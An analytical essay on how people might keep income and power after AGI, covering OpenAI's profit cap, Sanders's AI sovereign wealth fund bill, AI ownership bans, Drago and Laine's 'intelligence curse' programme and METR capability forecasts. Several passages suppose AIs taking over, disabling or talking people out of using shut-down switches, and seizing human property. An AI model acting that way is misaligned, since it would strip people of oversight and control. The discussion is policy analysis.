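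### OpenAI's profit cap

Replying directly to Laine, Alexander wrote that if he were worried about lock-in, his first priority would be to understand the restructuring that OpenAI had just announced. If it was as bad as he expected, he would try to push AI companies back towards OpenAI's arrangement of about 2020. Under that arrangement, a nonprofit controlled the company, investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above the caps went to the nonprofit. Alexander guessed that the plan was to distribute most of this profit as a UBI, though OpenAI never made the nonprofit's exact mission clear.

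OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it completed a restructuring that gave them ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares. It can also receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

As a simplified example of the change, suppose investors put in $1 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, so they could take out at most $100 billion.

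| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company. It is much worse if OpenAI captures a large part of the world's income, as Laine worries it will, although the extra shares could make up some of the difference. Under either arrangement, the public depends on how the nonprofit's directors use the money. On Trammell and Ho's scale this is still philanthropy, though a legal duty to serve a charitable purpose makes it more binding than a billionaire's promise.

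### A public stake in AI companies

Separately from the debate over Laine's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory version in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced on 18 June. AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a sovereign wealth fund. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says the commission would use those votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The fund would pay out 5% a year. At the office's $7 trillion valuation, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

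Many growing companies reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make these payments. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake would shrink to 25% in under 14 years, and the public's voting power would shrink with it.

Much of the criticism concerns the bill's scope. It covers any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that this is a huge group. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* lists data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics among the activities covered. A company just below the threshold would have a strong reason to stay there, because its owners could lose half the company if it made one more sale.

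The bill would also make it more expensive for existing private owners to raise money, because only their stakes would shrink when a company issued new shares. Axios reports that the government would receive half of any new shares, including those issued to pay employees. Suppose the public and private owners each hold half of a company, and it raises money by selling a 10% stake. Normally both would drop to 45%. Under the bill, the public would stay at 50% and the existing private owners would drop to 40%. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

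A more basic problem is that the state would profit from the companies it regulates. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that this would give the government a reason to help the company grow. Owning half of every large AI company would make the incentive far stronger, and voters would share it through their annual payments. The fund would also give the state a large income that does not depend on its people's work, which is the situation Laine fears. Much would depend on whether the commissioners could resist the president who nominated them.

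The idea is popular for now. In a survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling company Verasight, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc notes that the wording of such surveys can affect the answers. The survey also took place before any large campaign against the bill. California's wealth tax lost after opponents spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI companies facing the loss of half their stock would have even more reason to spend.

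In April 2026 OpenAI proposed something milder, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth (Newsday, 2026). By July the company had reportedly discussed giving the federal government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). At the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), that stake would be worth about $125 per American. A fund that paid out 5% of its value a year would give each person about $6. Sanders suspects that companies offering such stakes hope to "buy off the public". A stake this size would do almost nothing about lock-in unless OpenAI grew enormously and many other companies joined in.

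President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, which he would make voluntary. His administration has already bought into companies such as Intel. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials have considered holding AI shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for American children. Putting shares in these accounts would be a small form of universal basic capital. The Congressional Research Service wrote in late August that the White House had released no details as of July. As of December 2026, none of these proposals has become law, and Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

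### Giving away wealth while keeping control

Ownership and control of a company can be largely separated, as they are at Anthropic. Each of its seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a larger share than Sanders's bill would take. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that they can do this while keeping their votes. A separate trust elects most of the board.

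There may be good reasons for this, since ordinary shareholders might press Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety, and the trust is supposed to resist that pressure. But if the government bought ordinary Anthropic shares for every citizen, people would get a share of the profits and little say in the company's decisions. Bostrom's model has the same weakness if companies sell the world shares with few votes. Basic capital would give people more power than a UBI only if the law guaranteed that their shares carried real voting power.

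### Whether ownership would protect people

All of these schemes except philanthropy and UBI assume that owning capital will protect people after AGI. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which he wrote for his blog and reposted because of discussion about an essay on capital and AI, apparently Laine's. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the industrial revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence.

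One reason was that capital changed form. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. Millidge thinks that investing in everything, as aristocrats could in theory have done, is harder than it sounds. Index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones, some of which need little outside money. Investors also cannot judge exactly what each new business will be worth, so they cannot charge it the highest price it would pay for capital. Some of the gain therefore goes to whoever runs the business. If AIs run the businesses and can own property, they will accumulate capital.

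Even if existing owners lose only 1% of their share in each round of investment, they hold half of the total after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today keep less than half of newly created value. If they lose 50% of their share each round, it falls below 1% after seven rounds. Millidge still expects people to become much richer in absolute terms.

The comparison works only if AIs resemble industrialists. Industrialists could demand a large part of the gains because few people had their skills, whereas anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI. If the copies work as tools and cannot own anything, the gains go to their owners. One commenter on Millidge's essay similarly argued that humans would probably keep most of the capital if they solve alignment, meaning they can build AIs that reliably pursue their owners' goals. Millidge wants to prevent AIs from becoming able to copy themselves,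 trade and support themselves independently. Drago and Laine's proposed ban on ownership by AIs has a similar purpose.

His last argument applies no matter who legally owns the capital. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones. People could own every share and still have little idea what their companies were doing.

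Mowshowitz doubts that a ban on AI ownership would be practical, because AIs would find it hard to do business without owning anything. If they can own property, he expects the best investors among them to end up with all the capital. AIs might also take what humans have left while respecting each other's property, as others have often done to rich groups that lacked power. He quotes the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who mocks the belief that private property "will always be sacred and human". In Mowshowitz's account of Kulveit's argument, humans would lose their share of capital and their ability to use force, and then lose control of the state.

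If AIs stop obeying human law, every scheme in the table fails. Shares are worthless without courts to enforce ownership, and a UBI needs a state that can collect taxes. Switches might work a little longer, but only if the AIs could not disable them or persuade people not to use them.

The schemes differ more if the law holds and AIs can own property. In that case, basic capital made up of shares in today's companies is the most vulnerable, because new companies can outgrow them. Sanders's bill would do better than Millidge's argument might suggest, since it would also take half of each new AI company that passed the revenue threshold, and half of any shares issued later. A UBI could also last if the government taxed AI owners, but it would give people an income without much control over the economy that paid for it.

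If people keep legal ownership but AI managers make the decisions, a commission with half the votes has a better chance of controlling those managers than millions of small shareholders do. It could hire experts, demand information and replace a board. This partly reverses Trammell and Ho's ranking, because the scheme that gives individuals more direct control may leave them less able to use it. But a commission powerful enough to restrain AI companies would be worth capturing, and citizens who had lost influence over the state would have no shareholder votes of their own.

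## Keeping people able to rise and to influence events

Shares and cash payments would give people an income, but Laine ends his essay wanting individuals to remain able to change the world through successful ambition, which he did not know how to arrange. Four months later, he and Luke Drago gave a fuller answer in *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). They use the term "intelligence curse" for the loss of incentive to invest in people that the essay had described, and compare it with the way some governments neglect their citizens because those governments get their revenue from oil.

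Defenders of the analogy cite nineteenth-century Peru. Its government earned so much from selling guano as fertiliser that it abolished other taxes and put off building a modern tax system. Norway is the usual counterexample, and it already had a strong democracy when it found oil. That suggests institutions can resist the resource curse if they are strong before the money arrives.

Drago and Laine's programme has three parts: avert catastrophes, diffuse AI, and democratise institutions.

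### Averting catastrophes without centralising control

After an AI disaster, or to prevent one, a government might put all advanced AI under a single authority. That authority would control most of the economy and would need hardly anyone's cooperation. Drago and Laine do not expect it to give up its power, and point out that the Soviet state was also supposed to wither away.

They would rather make catastrophes unlikely in ways that let many people keep using AI. Their suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, using AI to rewrite insecure old software, and researching how to contain AI systems whose goals turn out to be wrong. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

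If powerful AI spreads before the defences are ready, it could cause the kind of disaster that leads to centralisation. Drago and Laine answer that a rogue AI would have more trouble taking over a world in which many others also have capable AI. They accept that this holds only if AI does not improve itself so fast that the first system to go wrong overtakes all the others.

### Diffusing AI

In the short term, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, instead of agents that do the whole job. An agent sets goals, plans and acts, while these tools would do only some of that and leave the rest to people. A small business could train a model further on its own local knowledge and sell something that a large AI company could not easily copy. As long as people still do part of the work, they earn wages and can buy assets, and employers and states have a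 selfish reason to educate them.

An AI system that replaces a skilled worker for $20,000 a year is a bargain for an employer but too expensive for most individuals. Drago and Laine therefore support open models, which anyone can download and run, because they force AI companies to charge less. They would also like people to have their own computing power, perhaps eventually a powerful chip in every home, though for now data centres run models more cheaply because they can pool requests from many users. People might also earn income from local data. If AI can analyse anything cheaply, more of the value may go to whoever can legally supply the information, so people should be able to keep their data from the large companies and sell access to it.

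Drago and Laine themselves expect "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff and then remove successive layers from the bottom up. If they are right, this plan's better tools would mostly help people who already have careers, while newcomers could not get started. They also concede that the tools may increase the rewards for exceptional talent, which would make incomes more unequal even while people still work.

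In the long term, each person would have an AI agent aligned in detail to them rather than to a company's policy or to human values in general. The agent would work for that person, drawing on their judgement, taste and unwritten knowledge, and the state would tax its earnings as the person's income.

It is unclear why these agents would earn their users much. Suppose customers pay $100 for a job that requires $20 of computing. Anyone with the hardware can run another agent and offer the same job for $90, and competition will push the price down towards $20. That $20 goes to whoever owns the hardware. The user earns more only by contributing something competitors lack, such as private data, or by owning the hardware. For a user who owns the hardware, the agent adds little to what universal basic capital would already provide.

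Drago and Laine also want a law that bars AIs from owning assets (including shares), sitting on boards or serving as senior executives. They want it passed before companies want to hand over these roles. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing entities called A-corps that would accumulate resources if they succeeded. It responds to the fear that people would lose power by arguing that they could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Drago and Laine doubt that those rights would remain effective once governments no longer needed people's work.

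The ban would stop AIs from building up wealth of their own, but one person could still own a million of them, so it would do nothing about lock-in among people. Companies could also comply by appointing a human director who approves whatever the AI recommends. Drago and Laine expect human managers to end up slowing some companies down, which would give companies a strong motive to do this.

### Democratising institutions

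Drago and Laine also propose more conventional political measures: campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and a more competent civil service. They want faster courts and legislatures too, because a president or prime minister equipped with AI could act before either could object. AI could also help citizens. Auditing systems could track which companies lobbied for a bill, and "digital advocates" trained on individuals' views could show policymakers what the public wants in far more detail than an opinion poll.

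Digital advocates give leaders information but no reason to act on it, and Drago and Laine argue that this reason will disappear. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, draws the natural conclusion that governments must pass such laws before they lose the incentive to. It supports this with the comparison to oil states, but overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

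In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a direct reply to the series, Vergne finds the proposed democratic measures inadequate. He thinks elections and legislatures are too slow for AI and too open to lobbying, and proposes permanent citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. Separate panels could deal with safety, the economic transition and rights. A random panel is harder to capture than a parliament because nobody knows in advance who will be on it, and its members have no campaigns to finance.

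Vergne's main example is the French climate convention of 2019–20, in which 150 citizens met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. He says that more than 60% of these are now policy, though the count depends heavily on whether it includes proposals the government weakened. The convention could only recommend, so its influence depended on politicians who still had to win votes. Lotteries would improve decisions, but assemblies would need binding powers to protect people from a government that had stopped caring about them.

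### How long human work will stay valuable

Much of the programme depends on how much time is left. Drago and Laine relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In April 2025 the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Drago and Laine calculated that, at that rate, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability and almost nine before it could complete year-long ones. They expected AI to take longer to automate vague work that requires a lot of context, and concluded that people had "at least a few years".

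Progress has been faster than that. METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to about 131 days, compared with about 196 days over the whole period it covers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the recent doubling time at 129 days and the horizon at 3 to 4 hours at 80% reliability and 16 hours or more at 50%. The table below assumes a horizon of 3.5 hours in October 2026 and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

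| Assumption | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine's forecast of April 2025 | Early 2032 | Early 2034 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
| Horizon doubles every 129 days | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

Counting every hour of the month or year would add about nine months to each date in the bottom row. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely affected the doubling time. At 129 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the dates by only about five months.

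The larger uncertainty is whether the trend will continue. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Cotra's January prediction that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a model had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI does some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate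 properly. But the estimate weakens Drago and Laine's hope that AI companies would find it more profitable to sell today's models than to spend their computing power on automating research.

METR warns against using a time horizon to measure how many jobs AI can do. Most of its tasks are self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, and its human testers resemble new hires more than experienced staff. The evidence on vague work supports Drago and Laine's expectation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people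 at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag the extrapolations by a little under two years at the recent pace, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

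*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides contrary evidence. The researchers gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for the newer model. These are complete projects that customers once paid for, so the sixteenfold rise is hard to dismiss as an effect of artificial tests. However, freelance projects come with a written brief, whereas employees often have to work out what the problem is.

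People may keep physical jobs much longer. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Past prices are a poor guide if AI learns to design and build robots, but even a ten-year delay would matter politically, because nurses and electricians could still strike. The delay would do less for wages if millions of former office workers competed for the same jobs.

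### What a temporary fix can achieve

Trammell and Patel call it "hopeless" to preserve labour's place in production permanently. As long as people remain a bottleneck, economic growth raises their wages, which increases the reward for replacing them. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and a machine that can do the same job costs $1 million a year. Even if the machine's cost never falls, it becomes the cheaper option after about 95 years if wages grow 3% a year, and after about 15 years if they grow 20%. Policies that favour tools over agents can only delay this, and the faster AI makes the economy grow, the shorter the delay.

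Drago and Laine had already conceded that their fix would not last. They object to considering only permanent solutions, because a few more years would give more people time to gain a stake in the AI economy and to organise politically. They especially fear that society will both notice full automation and go through it within a single election cycle.

A delay of a few years would not let people save much. Someone who saves $12,000 a year at a 5% return has about $132,000 after nine years but only $38,000 after three, and many people cannot save anything. The political benefit is probably larger. During the delay, voters who still have jobs could create public funds or give every citizen shares, which would reach people who have no savings. Without such laws, the delay would mainly help people who were already doing well.

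### Power without work

Trammell and Patel think democracy can survive the end of work, because people could keep the disruptive power that the shut-down switches are meant to provide. They compare this with physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work until work became sedentary and people started going to the gym. Society could similarly design ways for citizens to keep enough disruptive power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to bring society down.

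Kulveit replied in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that such threats mostly endanger other people, and that a state has less to fear from them the more it automates. If the threats did work, a large, free population would become a liability that a self-interested state would want to watch and restrict. States also depend on people because human officials do their thinking, human soldiers and police enforce their orders, and crowds can revolt. Kulveit expects all of these forms of dependence to weaken at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls. He accepts that the capacity to disrupt might still matter in the short term.

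Kulveit has the better argument against relying on fear. His objection is weaker against peaceful legal powers, such as a collective right to use shut-down switches. But a government that respected such a right would probably respect elections too, so the right adds little when people need it most. His list suggests a more practical safeguard, which is to keep people in the army, the police and the courts even after machines could do those jobs better. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order whether or not the economy needs them. But a state with rivals would be militarily weaker if it did this, and would be tempted to abandon the safeguard in a crisis.

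### What individuals can do now

Laine and Alexander both advise people to use the remaining years to shape the outcome instead of accumulating money. Laine thinks the present is an unusually good time for ambition because the future order is not yet fixed. Alexander argues in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that the last chance to get rich is also the last chance to influence the world, since anyone able to change it could find someone to pay them for doing so, or for not doing so. This is overstated, because voters and campaigners change things without anyone offering them a fortune, but it explains why the two chances would shrink together.

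A commenter on Laine's essay estimated that someone with $1 million and altruistic aims would do about 100 times as much good by giving it away now as by investing it to spend after AGI. The estimate assumes that another $10 billion for AI safety would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and the commenter added that other reasonable assumptions could reverse the result. The assumed effect of the $10 billion is close to a guess, so the factor of 100 deserves little weight. A better reason to act early is that few people are now trying to influence how AGI turns out, whereas after it arrives, anyone with savings will be competing for influence with everyone else who has them.

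Alexander also says that even the losers would be rich. He considers rule by oligarchs very unlikely, and points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. He jokes that the worst case for his readers is therefore owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

That would depend on lasting generosity, which Laine urges people to secure while they still have leverage. Amodei's pledge is one man's promise and has no legal force. He would have to keep it throughout what might be a very long life, and whoever controlled the fortune after him would have to honor it too.
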